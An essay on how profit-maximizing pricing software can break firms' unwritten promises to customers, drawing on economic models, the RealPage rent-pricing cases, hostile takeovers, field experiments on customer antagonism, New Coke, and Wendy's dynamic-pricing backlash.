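A shopkeeper can leave the price of snow shovels alone after a storm because raising it would feel wrong, without working out how many customers the increase would drive away. Software that picks the most profitable price needs to estimate how many customers would leave, how soon, and what they would have spent. If those estimates are missing or too low, the software will recommend breaking promises that the firm would do better to keep. Even with accurate estimates, it will find promises that the firm kept only because nobody had noticed that breaking them would be profitable.

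### Counting too few weeks

In the earlier example, a firm could charge a regular customer an extra $20 today, at a 10% risk of losing the $5 a week that the customer brings in. Counting all future weeks, the expected loss is $49.50, so the firm should not charge the extra $20. Now suppose that software judges every price by its effect on profit over the following four weeks. Four weeks of this customer's business are worth about $19.50 today, so the software counts an expected loss of only $1.95. It charges the extra $20 and leaves the firm $29.50 worse off on average. This is a mistaken breach, because the software left most of the loss out of its calculation. It would have to count 52 weeks of future business before it turned down the $20.

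Pricing tests have the same weakness. Take a shop selling something that costs it $10 a unit. The elasticity of demand, e, is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. If e is the same at every price, profit is highest when the shop's margin makes up a share 1/e of the price, which gives

price = cost × e/(e − 1)

Okun argued that demand is much more elastic in the long run, so let the elasticity e be 2 in the first few weeks, while customers still buy out of habit, and 4 once they have had time to look around. The best long-run price is $10 × 4/3, or $13.33, which the shop already charges. The shop then runs a short test, and the software measures an elasticity of 2 and recommends $10 × 2/1, or $20.

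| Stage | Price | Units sold per week | Weekly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | $13.33 | 100 | $333 |
| First weeks at the new price | $20 | 44 | $444 |
| After customers have looked around | $20 | 20 | $198 |

Profit first rises by 33%, so the test looks like a success, but profit then settles 41% below its original level. Another short test may not reveal the mistake. If customers come back as slowly as they left, a brief return to $13.33 would raise weekly sales from 20 to only 44, and profit would drop from $198 to $148, so the software would choose $20 again.

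These elasticities are invented, and the gap between them may be smaller in real shops. A manager chasing a quarterly target could make the same error. But the median firm in Blinder's survey changed its prices 1.3 times a year, so it had months to see how customers responded before the next change. Software that reprices every day makes its next decision long before the effects of the last one appear, unless the firm keeps a holdout group on the old price.

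### When few customers notice

Now suppose the software counts every future week, but only 2% of customers would notice the extra $20 and leave. The true loss is 0.02 × $5 × 99, or $9.90, so the firm comes out $10.10 ahead. A longer horizon or a better forecast would not prevent this profitable breach, because the forecast already covers every future week and is correct.

Automated pricing probably makes breaches harder to notice. A regular customer can remember the old price if a shop changes its prices twice a year, but may have no stable price to remember if they change several times a day. A customer who then pays more than last time can't tell whether costs rose, demand rose or the shop took advantage.

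Hidden breaches carry a risk of their own. Suppose that if a journalist exposed the practice, 10% of customers would leave instead of 2%. Exposure would cost the firm a further $39.60 per customer, so a chance of slightly more than one in four would wipe out the $10.10 gain. Software that learns only from past sales has no record of a scandal that hasn't happened yet. It will in effect treat the risk as zero, so it may choose a breach whose expected cost exceeds its gain.

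### Goodwill that nobody measures

Some losses are hard to include in a forecast. Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) gives the standard economic account of what happens to work that nobody can measure. A job usually has several parts, and an employer can measure only some of them. A worker on a fixed wage typically takes reasonable care over all of them. If the employer adds a strong bonus for one part, the worker shifts attention to it and gives less to the rest. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time on curiosity and clear thinking. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a flat wage can be best even when the employer can measure some of the work well.

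A shop manager on a salary with a small bonus loses little by sparing a regular customer a price increase, and she may like being thought fair. Pricing software has no such preference, and its objective consists entirely of what the firm can measure. It therefore resembles a worker paid only on commission, and it gives goodwill no weight unless someone adds goodwill to the objective.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) argues that an objective given to a machine is incomplete in the same way as a contract, because nobody can list everything that matters. Someone hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because customs, law and ordinary decency fill the gap. A robot rewarded only for delivering boxes has none of these to guide it. The understandings between firms and customers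 fill the same kind of gap, so an optimizer that follows its objective literally will tend to miss them.

In *Algorithmic Pricing*, Spann, Bertini and colleagues (2024) surveyed 71 pricing managers, about two-thirds of them at companies that used pricing algorithms. The most common inputs to the pricing software were data on costs (75.7%) and on past revenue or profit (73%), while just over half of the companies used information about customers' past behaviour. These are mostly records of what people bought, so a regular customer who feels cheated but hasn't left yet looks the same in them as a satisfied one. The sample is small, and the managers volunteered through a professional network and LinkedIn, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

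### Knowing who cannot leave

The 10% risk of losing a customer is an average. Suppose half of a firm's customers have few alternatives and would leave only 2% of the time, while the other half would leave 18% of the time. A manager who can't tell them apart compares the $20 gain with the average loss of $49.50 and keeps the promise to everyone. Software that can tell them apart keeps the promise to the customers who would readily leave, because the average loss on them is $89.10, but charges the captive customers the extra $20, because the average loss on them is only $9.90.

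In this example, the captive customers most needed protection, and they had it only because the firm couldn't tell them from the mobile ones. Better data remove that protection even when the software works correctly, so this is another profitable breach. Respondents in the Canadian surveys condemned this kind of breach most, in the story of the landlord and the tenant who was unlikely to move. The firm may still hold back if customers talk to one another, since the mobile half might leave over how it treats the captive half.

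Some firms already have predictions of this kind. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords across the United States. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes two RealPage models that predict whether a tenant will renew an expiring lease, one of which takes the new rent into account. According to the statement, these predictions help forecast how many flats will be available. It does not allege that tenants who were likely to stay paid more for that reason, but a landlord who wanted to charge them more would need much the same prediction.

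### Fewer exceptions

Leasing agents, who show flats and sign leases, used to bargain over the rent. In a 2022 investigation, ProPublica reported that RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, discouraged bargaining. It also reported that one of the algorithm's developers thought leasing agents had "too much empathy" compared with computer-generated pricing. In some cases the company advised landlords to accept more empty flats in return for higher rents. Landlords could reject a recommendation, but former employees said landlords adopted as many as 90% of them. Bisnow, a property news outlet, cited a Justice Department filing that gave a range of 80% to 90%.

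The government's complaint (Federal Register, 2025) alleges that RealPage worked to keep acceptance of its recommendations high by making them easy to accept and slow to decline, pushing clients to approve them automatically, and using its pricing advisors as a "check and balance" on property managers. Under such a system, an agent who wants to spare a tenant an increase must do extra work and perhaps justify the decision to an advisor, so exceptions can become rare even if nobody forbids them.

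These are allegations, and the acceptance rates do not show how often an agent would have charged less, since agents may have agreed with most of the recommendations. Discretion could also hurt tenants, because an agent free to do one tenant a favour is also free to squeeze another who seems nervous or ill-informed. Spann and colleagues cite a study by Calder-Wang and Kim, which found that buildings with rent-setting software adjusted their rents more in response to booms and busts than others in the same market. These adjustments break an understanding that rents will stay steady, but they can help tenants when demand is weak.

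In the legal case against RealPage, prosecutors alleged a different wrong, that competing landlords had pooled private data through the software and so aligned their rents. In Marketplace's *The pitfalls of letting an algorithm set the rent*, the reporter behind the investigation relayed RealPage's defence that it used aggregated data lawfully and that its software led to less collusion than agents' old habit of phoning one another about rents.

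Even so, part of the federal settlement protects discretion. RealPage may not prohibit or impede landlords from overriding a recommendation, and each landlord must set its own limits for automatic acceptance. With narrow exceptions, the software may no longer use competitors' private data to calculate a rent, and RealPage may train its models on that data only if it is at least a year old and does not come from active leases. A monitor will check compliance for three years. Any limit on how far rents can move must also apply equally to increases and decreases. The government was concerned about "guardrails" that tended to push rents up, but the rule also seems to require a landlord who uses the software to cap increases for the tenants' sake to cap reductions as well.

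A federal judge approved the Justice Department's antitrust settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). The settlement did not require RealPage to admit wrongdoing, according to WSOC-TV, a Charlotte station. A separate class action ended in settlements worth nearly $360 million to renters (Strupp, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, 2026). The states' suit continues, and the Illinois Attorney General announced in October 2026 that a court had refused to dismiss it (*Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage*, 2026).

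Lawmakers in California and New York have also passed laws against rent-setting software, and cities including Philadelphia and Seattle have banned it (Fortune, 2025). New York's law has been on hold since September 2026, when a federal judge granted a preliminary injunction, finding RealPage "marginally" likely to win on free-speech grounds (Law360, *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*). The state asked the judge to reconsider, and RealPage opposed the request in late October (Law360, *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*).

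### A decision-maker who never made the promise

Economists had a similar debate in the 1980s, when corporate raiders were buying companies against their managers' wishes. The target's share price usually jumped, and many economists took the increase as a measure of how much better the new owners would run the business. Shleifer and Summers (1988), in *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers*, argued that much of the gain could come from broken promises.

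A firm that pays workers less at first and more later has a reason to break the deal once the workers have done their part, and concern for its reputation does not always stop it. Shleifer and Summers suggested that shareholders therefore appoint managers who will keep their word even when breaking it would be more profitable. Someone who has risen through a company over twenty or thirty years with other people's help is likely to feel an obligation to them. Workers trust such a manager, and the firm benefits from that trust. A raider then buys the shares, dismisses the manager and keeps the higher pay the workers had been expecting. The takeover has to be a surprise, because workers who expected it would never have relied on the promise.

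Small changes in pay can matter a great deal to shareholders, because most firms spend far more on wages than they earn in profit. Shleifer and Summers imagine a firm with $100 in sales, $70 in wages, $20 in materials and $10 in profit. At a 10% cost of capital, the firm is worth $100. Paying workers 5% more than necessary costs $3.50 a year and lowers that value by $35. Spending half the profits on projects worth only half their cost would lower it by $25. A raider could therefore gain more from a modest pay cut than from ending waste on that scale.

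Shleifer and Summers's main example is Carl Icahn's takeover of the airline TWA in 1985. Pilots accepted pay cuts of around 30% and machinists 15%, while many flight attendants lost their jobs to newcomers on about half the pay. Shleifer and Summers put the savings at $200 million a year or more. They discounted this at 25% because TWA was so risky, which gives a value of $800 million, or $600 million after subtracting the stake in the company that workers received in return. That is about one and a half times the premium that Icahn paid to shareholders. But they admit that TWA is a poor example of broken trust. Its labour relations were already bad, its managers seem to have resisted mainly to keep their own jobs, and the takeover probably made the airline more efficient.

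In a reply to Shleifer and Summers in the same volume, Bengt Holmström considered the idea that a raider can break a promise easily because he "never made any promise", but doubted it. If shareholders had chosen the trustworthy managers, he asked, why didn't they dismiss those managers themselves and keep the whole gain? He thought it more likely that managers had been generous to workers for a quiet life. After years of giving in, they could not suddenly be credible as tough negotiators, whereas a raider arrived with a reputation for toughness.

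Williamson argued that weak competition had allowed airlines and other sheltered industries to pay high wages until deregulation let in cheaper rivals and forced wages down. This can be checked in principle, because if competition caused the pay cuts, customers should soon enjoy lower prices too, whereas in a pure breach of trust the shareholders keep the money. Williamson thought the examples fitted his account better, but acknowledged that nobody had yet assembled the data to decide. Bhide (1988), in a thesis on hostile takeovers, found only two significant consequences: companies sold off unrelated businesses, and some businesses passed from public to private ownership. The analysis suggested that both were good for the economy.

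There was also little evidence that takeovers had damaged trust more widely. Shleifer and Summers quote former employees of Trans Union who said, after its merger, that they would never trust a large corporation again. Holmström answered that the people to ask were workers at other firms that might be taken over next. If they had lost faith in promises of later rewards, they should be demanding higher pay at the start, and he did not know whether they were.

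Parts of this debate about raiders also apply to pricing software. A manager who has served the same customers for twenty years probably feels bound by what they expect. Pricing software has no such sense of obligation, and the people who configure it at head office may never have heard of those expectations. Holmström's objection applies too, because an owner who wants to break a promise can order the manager to do it. The more serious danger may be that the owner doesn't know the promise exists. Icahn knew whose pay he was cutting, but a retailer that installs pricing software to save time could end hundreds of local understandings without anyone deciding to.

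### Someone else to blame

A manager who does know about a promise may find it easier to break if an intermediary does it. In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (2010), Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber asked people to share money with a passive recipient, either directly or by hiring an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when an agent decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Hiring an agent let people keep money they might have hesitated to keep if they had made the decision themselves.

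*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) reports an experiment in which one player could choose a fair or an unfair division of money, or leave the choice to a second player. The recipients could then pay to punish either player. When the second player chose the unfair division, the recipients directed most of their punishment at that player. They punished the first player less for delegating than for choosing the unfair division directly.

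If customers respond to software in the same way, delegation makes them less likely to punish the firm. In the $20 example, the breach becomes profitable once the chance of losing the customer falls to about 4%, so even a partial shift of blame could be enough. But the agents in both experiments were people, who could refuse to be unfair and whom others could hold responsible. Nobody can punish a pricing algorithm, so customers may blame the company that bought it. In an interview about RealPage broadcast by KUAC (2022), the host suggested that the software let people be hard-hearted by hiding behind it. That is a plausible reading of the landlords' motives, but an interviewer's remark is not evidence of them. A later section covers experiments in which people delegate to AI, which provide a closer test.

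### How software could keep promises better

A firm can set its software to maximize lifetime value, which is the total profit it expects from a customer over the whole relationship, instead of counting only four weeks. In the original $20 example, the software would then leave the price alone. This prevents mistaken breaches when the forecast is good. It doesn't protect captive customers or those who wouldn't notice being overcharged, because overcharging them raises lifetime value too. To protect them, the firm has to set a limit that the software may not cross and accept lower profits.

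Some firms set limits on their pricing algorithms. Spann and colleagues describe a company that runs more than 220 gift shops in zoos, aquariums and museums across the United States and Canada. It used to change prices only twice a year because printing new tags was expensive. Electronic shelf labels let it change prices as often as it likes, but its managers insisted on keeping a person involved. They set minimum and maximum prices, restricted overnight changes and the number of changes per week, and limited the price gap between similar products. These limits prevent the algorithm from pricing a toy raccoon at $10 and a toy penguin at $90. The company also introduced the system gradually, starting with about 20% of its product categories and reaching 60% by the seventh year.

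The managers may have had ordinary commercial reasons for setting these limits, which Spann and colleagues do not describe as promises. Still, the case shows that software can work within the kind of restrictions customers would want. In the survey of pricing managers, about half of the firms with pricing algorithms still changed prices once a quarter or less. Optimization also does not always mean charging more. In one study that Spann and colleagues cite, Airbnb hosts who adopted the platform's pricing tool charged 5.7% less on average and earned 8.6% more.

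Even a cost-based rule can violate dual entitlement. Suppose the shop in the pricing test uses the correct long-run formula, so that its price is 4/3 of its cost. If the cost rises from $10 to $11, the price rises from $13.33 to $14.67. The shop has added $1.33 to cover a $1 increase, so its profit on each unit has gone up. Under dual entitlement it may pass on only the dollar, as the grocer did with his 30 cents on lettuce. To follow the norm, the shop would have to fix its margin in dollars, so that price moves one for one with cost.

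Once a firm has chosen such a rule, software may well apply it more reliably than a manager would. A manager who is about to miss a sales target or leave for another job has little reason to care about next year's customers, but a limit in the code still applies on the last day of the quarter. The limit can stop staff from breaking a promise, but it does much less to stop the owner. Coca-Cola's signs were public and expensive to replace, whereas a firm can change a software setting in a minute without any customer knowing. The limit becomes a credible promise only if the firm publishes it or lets an outsider check it.

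A firm may also commit to a rule that customers would not choose. Spann and colleagues report a study by Brown and MacKay of allergy medicine prices at the five largest online retailers. Retailers that updated their prices weekly charged about 30% more than the retailer that updated most often, and those that updated daily charged about 10% more. Retailers with steadier prices charged more because frequent updating makes it easier to undercut rivals.

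Strict rules can also hurt customers by preventing generous exceptions along with unfair ones. A manager who must charge the software's price can't waive a fee for a stranded motorist, just as she can't overcharge one. A firm can avoid much of this problem by letting staff override the software only in the customer's favour.

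## Do customers punish a seller that breaks a promise?

A firm that cares only about profit keeps an unwritten promise because some customers would leave if it didn't. In the Canadian surveys, most people said they would go five minutes further to avoid an unfair shop, but they didn't have to act on their answers. Field experiments, in which a real firm varies its prices and counts later orders, give a better idea of how many customers leave.

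### Customers who had paid too much

In *Price Stickiness and Customer Antagonism*, Anderson and Simester (2010) followed more than 50,000 customers of a retailer for 28 months. The retailer sent out two versions of a catalogue. One offered 36 items at an average of 62% off and the other at an average of 34% off, according to Roberto (2012) in *How to Anger Your Best Customers*. Some recipients had earlier paid full price, so they could see from the deep discounts that they could have paid far less.

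Time reported that these customers placed almost 15% fewer orders afterwards if they had received the deep discounts rather than the shallow ones. Of those who had received the deep discounts, 34% ordered nothing, compared with 27% of those who had received the shallow ones. The seven-point difference is a rough field estimate of q, the chance that a customer leaves. In the earlier example of a regular who brings in $5 a week, a 7% chance that the customer leaves costs the firm $34.65 on average, more than the $20 it could gain by overcharging.

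The best customers, meaning those who had bought most recently and at the highest prices, reacted most. Anderson and Simester report that revenue from them fell by an average of more than $90 each. These customers also bought less of the firm's other products, and the effect lasted for the whole 28 months. The firm lost about $155,000 in profit, but that is only about $3 for each customer in the experiment, so a pricing system that tracked average sales might well have missed it. A second firm, in a different product category, produced similar results.

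It is less clear that these customers were punishing a broken promise. The retailer had cut its prices, but it had never said it wouldn't. Time suggested that some customers may take a deep discount as a sign of poor quality. Others may have regretted buying too early. Rotemberg (2008), in *Behavioral Aspects of Price Setting, and Their Policy Implications*, describes experiments in which people became less satisfied with a purchase when they learned they could have paid less by waiting. Customers may also stock up during a sale and need less later. Anderson and Simester say they ruled out the alternative explanations, but regret and resentment are hard to tell apart from order records.

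In an earlier catalogue study, *Long Run Effects of Promotion Depth on New versus Established Customers*, Anderson and Simester (2004) found that deep discounts reduced later buying by established customers but increased it among first-time customers. A firm that judges a sale by how many new customers it attracts will therefore tend to overlook the later purchases it loses from established ones.

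In another of their field tests, which comes closer to measuring unfairness, a mail-order firm charged more for larger sizes of women's clothing. Anderson and Simester (2008), in *Does Demand Fall When Customers Perceive That Prices Are Unfair*, found that customers who needed those sizes reacted badly to being charged more than customers who wore small sizes, apparently because they thought it unfair. The premium reduced gross profit by 6% to 8%. Larger garments take more cloth, so the firm could probably have justified at least part of the premium by its costs.

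In Andreas Leibbrandt's laboratory experiment, reported in *Behavioral reactions to price discrimination*, customers were less likely to buy if they had to pay more than someone else, but price discrimination did not antagonize them in general. Sellers still avoided it when prices were public.

### An increase that customers got used to

A recent experiment with price increases found much less lasting damage. For *Reference-Dependent Pricing*, Xu (2026) worked with a company that sells fresh food from vending machines in American offices, hospitals and schools. Xu randomly assigned 818 locations to keep their prices or raise them by 3% or 6%, and held the new prices for three to six months. Prices had been stable for more than eight months before the experiment, so regular customers probably knew what prices to expect.

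Xu could measure visits separately from purchases because customers see a machine's prices only after they activate its screen. At the first locations to raise prices by 3%, visits fell sharply, then recovered over the following months. The share of visits that ended in a purchase also fell, but recovered less. By the end, Xu could not detect any effect on quantity sold or revenue.

Xu then briefly cut prices at some locations in all three groups to the same level, 7% below the original. Customers who were used to prices 10% higher generated 1% to 3% more revenue at the same discounted price. The effect was clear in the first four weeks and had disappeared by the second four, presumably because people had started to see the discount as normal. This fits Herz and Taubinsky's laboratory findings on how people get used to a price.

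The result also means that short pricing tests can mislead in either direction. In the earlier example of the shop, customers drifted away slowly, so a short test made a price increase look too profitable. At the vending machines, they stayed away at first and then came back, so a short test would make an increase look less profitable than it is. A firm therefore can't correct its tests by assuming that long-run losses are larger than short-run ones. Xu estimates that a firm that allowed for customers' memory of past prices would earn about 28% more profit than one that relied on a standard test.

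Customers can also learn to wait for low prices. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) described a ten-week experiment at a Chilean supermarket chain. For five weeks, some stores offered 30% off certain products and others offered 10% off. All the stores then offered the same discounts. Customers who had seen the larger discounts kept shopping there, but they were 22.4% more likely to buy whatever was on offer.

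The catalogue and the vending machines differ in too many ways to compare directly. A 3% increase on a $7.75 item is about 23 cents, whereas the catalogue customers discovered they could have saved more than half. The vending machines also had little direct competition, so an annoyed customer would often have had to go without lunch or walk some distance for it.

### New Coke

Coca-Cola at first feared that customers would punish it for breaking its promise about its drink, and later provoked that punishment. In the late 1920s the company ran short of Merchandise No. 5, an ingredient containing an extract of coca leaves with the cocaine removed. American law allowed only two companies to import the leaves, and they could not keep up with demand. Coca-Cola could have dropped the extract, and hardly anyone would have tasted the difference. Instead it lobbied Congress for a larger supply and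 accepted new taxes and processing costs, which it estimated in 1930 had raised the cost of the ingredient from $1.11 to $1.51 a pound.

Levy and Young calculate that this cost the company between about $1.2 million and $3.1 million a year in the 1930s, at 2018 prices. They treat the sum as a lower bound on what managers thought a breach would cost. It was only about 0.6% of net profit, so it doesn't prove that the managers expected a disaster. They seem to have feared that if a rumour spread that the coca was gone, people might believe they could taste the difference.

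In 1985 Coca-Cola openly changed Coke's formula. Coke's market share had fallen from 60% after the Second World War to 22% in 1984, and in the company's own blind tests people preferred Pepsi. Its chemists developed a sweeter formula, without Merchandise No. 5, that beat Pepsi and the old Coke in 190,000 blind tests. The company launched New Coke on April 23 and withdrew the original.

Within a week, more than 1,000 people a day were phoning the Atlanta headquarters to complain, and by early June 8,000 a day were. The company eventually received 400,000 calls and 40,000 letters. Many of the letter writers said Coca-Cola had betrayed them, and one complained that his reward for years of loyalty was "having the rug pulled out from under me". On July 11, after 79 days, the company announced the return of the original as Coca-Cola Classic.

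The company had spent $4 million developing and testing the formula, and its bottlers lost $30 million on unsold stock. Levy and Young believe the loss of goodwill was much larger. They cite Simon and Sullivan, who estimated from the share price that the launch reduced the value of the brand by about 15%. That would be roughly $240 million in 1985, or seven times the other two losses combined. But a share price reflects what investors expect, and the company's revenue rose between 1985 and 1986. The complaints are much better documented than any lasting loss of customers.

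To explain why so many people complained, Levy and Young use a distinction that the economist Albert Hirschman drew in 1970. When a firm gets worse, customers can leave, which he called exit, or protest, which he called voice. Loyalty makes leaving harder and so makes protest more likely. Hirschman expected people to stop buying a cheap everyday product without complaining when there were good substitutes. Coke was cheap and had many substitutes, but decades of advertising had persuaded its drinkers that nothing else could replace it.

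Levy and Young formalize this by giving each customer a number T, which determines how the customer responds to the change. In an invented example, a customer gets a benefit of 0.2T from staying quiet, 0.5T − 3 from complaining and 0.8T − 9 from leaving, where the customer loses 3 by complaining and 9 by leaving. Customers with T below 10 stay quiet, those between 10 and 20 complain, and those above 20 leave. If a good substitute reduces the loss from leaving to 6, everyone above 10 leaves and nobody complains. A firm with strong rivals may therefore lose customers without warning. However, the model allows each customer only one response, whereas many Coke drinkers both protested and refused to buy.

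Levy and Young also discuss a psychological explanation of the episode that doesn't depend on a broken promise, which is that people resist losing a freedom they had, in this case the freedom to drink the old Coke. They note that many customers seemed to mind the disappearance of the old drink more than the arrival of the new one. When the company launched Coke Zero in 2005, it kept Diet Coke on sale. In practice the two explanations are close, since customers thought Coca-Cola had promised that the old drink would always be there.

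Either way, the blind tests could not have predicted the reaction, because participants judged which of several unlabelled drinks tasted better without knowing that their answers might remove one of them from the shops. Pricing software has the same problem if its tests measure how customers respond to a price but not to learning that the firm has changed its policy.

### Fairness in models of pricing

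Economists have built customers' anger into models of pricing in two main ways. In one, from Rotemberg's *Fair Pricing* (2004), customers treat a firm as fair unless its behaviour lets them reject the idea that it is at least somewhat benevolent towards them. If they can reject it, they get angry, which is costly to the firm. A firm may therefore hold its price steady when its costs change a little, to avoid making customers angry.

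In the version of the model published in 2011, Rotemberg also concludes that a firm trying to look benevolent might charge different prices to groups with different incomes, but would not charge people more for being less sensitive to price. For example, such a firm might give pensioners a discount, but would not charge a tenant higher rent for being unlikely to move.

In the model of Eyster and colleagues, customers buy less of a product when they think its markup, the ratio of price to cost, is too high. They do so because they enjoy the product less, not because they want to punish anyone. The outcome depends on what they know about costs.

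| What customers know | The firm's markup | Effect of a 1% cost increase on the price |
|---|---|---|
| They can see the firm's costs | Lower than if nobody cared about fairness | Rises by 1% |
| They work out costs correctly from the price | The same as if nobody cared | Rises by 1% |
| They infer too little about costs from the price | Lower than if nobody cared | Rises by less than 1% |

In the second case, customers know exactly how the firm sets its price, so they conclude that a higher price means a proportionally higher cost. Because no price makes the markup look worse, their concern for fairness has no effect.

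The third case is the realistic one, according to Eyster and colleagues. For customers who have got used to the firm's prices, a simple version of the model gives

markup = 1 + 1/((1 + γθ)ε − 1)

Here ε is the elasticity of demand if nobody cared about fairness, θ is how strongly customers care about it, and γ, between 0 and 1, is how far they fail to infer costs from prices. Suppose a product costs $10 and ε is 4. If θ is 0, the markup is 4/3 and the price is $13.33, as in the earlier shop example. If θ is 1 and γ is 0.5, the markup is 1.2 and the price is $12. A 1% increase in cost then raises the price by about 0.93%, because customers mistake part of the increase for profiteering and the firm gives up some of its margin to limit their reaction.

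Real prices respond even less to changes in cost. Eyster and colleagues average four studies of manufacturers in Sweden, India, Mexico and the United States and find that a 1% change in cost moves prices by about 0.4%, though other theories can explain this too. Laboratory markets provide more specific support, because prices there adjusted more fully when buyers could see the change in cost.

In this model, customers cannot see a firm's costs and judge its markup from the price alone. A firm whose costs fall can therefore leave its price unchanged and keep the saving without making customers angrier. For the same reason, customers blame an honest firm for passing on a higher cost.

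Firms seem to know roughly how customers will react. In Blinder's survey, 64% of firms said customers do not tolerate price increases when demand rises, and 71% said customers do tolerate them when costs rise. Eyster and colleagues interviewed 31 French bakers in 2007. The bakers raised the price of bread when flour, utilities or wages cost more, but refused to raise it at weekends, in the tourist season or when a local competitor was on holiday. They expected customers to get angry and leave if they did. Their trade union publishes a detailed breakdown of the price of bread, which lets customers see the costs.

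If demand falls smoothly as a price starts to look unfair, software that experiments with prices will detect the lost sales and limit its price increases, at least when customers react quickly. In Rotemberg's model, however, customers behave normally until they lose patience with the firm, so many small experiments may have no visible effect on sales until one of them angers customers.

### When a machine sets the price

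People may be less offended by a price difference if an algorithm chose it. Nofar Duani, Alixandra Barasch and Vicki Morwitz studied prices based on characteristics such as age and gender in *Demographic Pricing in the Digital Age* (2024). Participants considered such prices fairer when an algorithm had set them than when a human had, partly because they felt less judged. Barasch told the University of Colorado Boulder that people see an algorithm's decision "as more just math, not personal". The study's findings fit the earlier experiments on shifting blame by delegation.

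*Exploring Consumer Perceptions of Fairness in Human-Developed vs. AI-Based Pricing Algorithms* (2025) surveyed 600 followers of the English Premier League about dynamic pricing. The fans rated algorithms designed by humans as significantly fairer than those driven by AI, apparently because they found the AI systems less transparent.

The first study compared a human with an algorithm and the second compared two kinds of algorithm, so their findings don't strictly contradict each other. People may trust a machine not to look down on them and still dislike a price that nobody can explain. Both studies also measured judgments of fairness, and a customer who calls a price slightly fairer will not necessarily buy more.

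Customers may care more about the information used to set a price than about who or what set it. Gizem Yalcin Williams, a marketing researcher who worked on the survey of pricing managers by Spann and colleagues, makes this point in Texas McCombs' *Dynamic Pricing Can Optimize Profits but Alienate Customers*. She suggests that shoppers might react differently to the same price depending on whether they think it reflects their shopping history, their location or something else about them. She also says that customers feel cheated when a price falls after they buy and clever when it rises. The research behind these remarks was a survey and five interviews with pricing experts, so they are best treated as hypotheses about customers.

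An algorithm that learns from purchases may also give customers a new way to push back. Porat argues in *Bargaining with Algorithms* that people can bargain with such a system by changing what they buy. In his experiment, participants could repeatedly buy a $10 gift card at a price that an algorithm set based on their earlier decisions. Refusing a high price could lower the next one, without the customer complaining or leaving for good. But customers can bargain this way only if they know that the algorithm tracks their decisions.

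### From complaint to exit

Rivals make it easier for customers to leave a seller, but protect them only if those rivals behave better than the seller does. If every shop in town raises prices when demand rises, an angry customer has no better shop to switch to. Firms may still restrain themselves to seem decent. *Anger and Regulation* (Di Tella and Dubra, 2009) describes how all firms can end up avoiding abusive prices even though few truly care about their customers, and how the amount of competition affects whether this can last.

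Frequent purchases make a customer more valuable and give her more chances to notice a change, but they also help her get used to it, as the regulars at the vending machines seem to have done. Customers can also keep up a 28-month boycott of a catalogue more easily than a boycott of machines that sell the only fresh food in their building.

Shoppers often don't know the price of what they buy. Rotemberg cites a study in which interviewers stopped shoppers within 30 seconds of their putting an item in the trolley. Fewer than half could give its exact price, and about a quarter said they didn't know it. At a French hypermarket, 14% of shoppers called a price 20% above normal a good deal, or one 20% below normal a bad deal, for products they regularly bought. When Nabisco raised the regular price of its saltine crackers, sales barely fell, even when competing brands had not raised theirs. Vincent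 (2012), in *Price Stickiness in Customer Markets with Reference Prices*, notes that most consumers compare very few products on a typical shopping trip.

Customers can punish a seller for breaking a promise only if they notice. Coca-Cola publicized none of its earlier changes to the formula, such as a temporary switch from cane sugar to beet sugar in 1918, and Levy and Young found no evidence that anyone noticed. Firms that charge different people different prices have a similar reason to keep quiet. In *Price fairness and strategic obfuscation*, Allender, Liaukonyte and colleagues analyse when a firm profits from making its prices hard to compare, so that customers who would resent paying more than others don't find out that they are.

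## What happened when everyday prices began to follow demand?

Customers can hardly miss a price that rises because the afternoon is hot, though they may never discover that a shop charges different people different prices. Several disputes since 1999 have involved a firm that tied a familiar price to demand, or seemed about to. Many customers complained, but there is little evidence that many stopped buying.

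### A vending machine with a thermometer

By 1999 Coca-Cola had long since dropped its five-cent price, but people still expected a can from a machine to cost the same on hot and cold days. That October, the company's chairman, Douglas Ivester, told the Brazilian magazine *Veja* about a machine that would raise the price in hot weather. According to CNNfn's *Coke price rises with heat* (1999), he called Coca-Cola a product "whose utility varies from moment to moment" and thought it "fair that it should be more expensive" in the summer heat because people want a cold drink more then.

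Ivester meant that a fair price matches what the drink is worth to the buyer at that moment. Most Canadians in the 1980s surveys meant almost the opposite when they objected to higher snow shovel prices after a storm. Pepsi saw an opportunity, and its spokesman said such machines "exploit consumers".

Coca-Cola soon denied any plan to vary prices and said it was exploring technology to improve product availability and promotions, the South China Morning Post reported in *Coke left looking dumb over smart-vendor tests*. When it later agreed to spend $100 million on connected machines that would signal when they were empty, a spokesman promised the company would never use the technology to "take unfair advantage of consumers", according to the trade site Just Drinks.

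Coca-Cola backed down in response to public criticism before it had any sales data, so nobody knows how many sales the plan would have lost. CNNfn reported a test in Japan, but a company spokesman said at the time that the machine had not reached any consumer market. The spokesman had also suggested that machines could charge less at quiet times, such as evenings in an office building. Discounts when demand is low can produce the same prices as surcharges when demand is high, but the Canadian surveys suggest that customers would resent the discounts less.

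### Wendy's and the lunchtime burger

The American burger chain Wendy's made a similar argument 25 years later, after a public backlash. Customers were used to paying the same for a burger at noon as at three in the afternoon. In February 2024 the chain's chief executive, Kirk Tanner, told investors that it would test dynamic pricing on new digital menu boards. Headlines about "Uber-style" surge pricing followed, and a boycott hashtag trended on social media. Burger King ran a promotion called "No urge to surge", according to The Conversation.

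Within days, Wendy's said that the media had misconstrued its remarks and that it would not raise prices when its restaurants were busiest. It said the menu boards might let it offer discounts at slower times. It also launched a month-long $1 burger deal.

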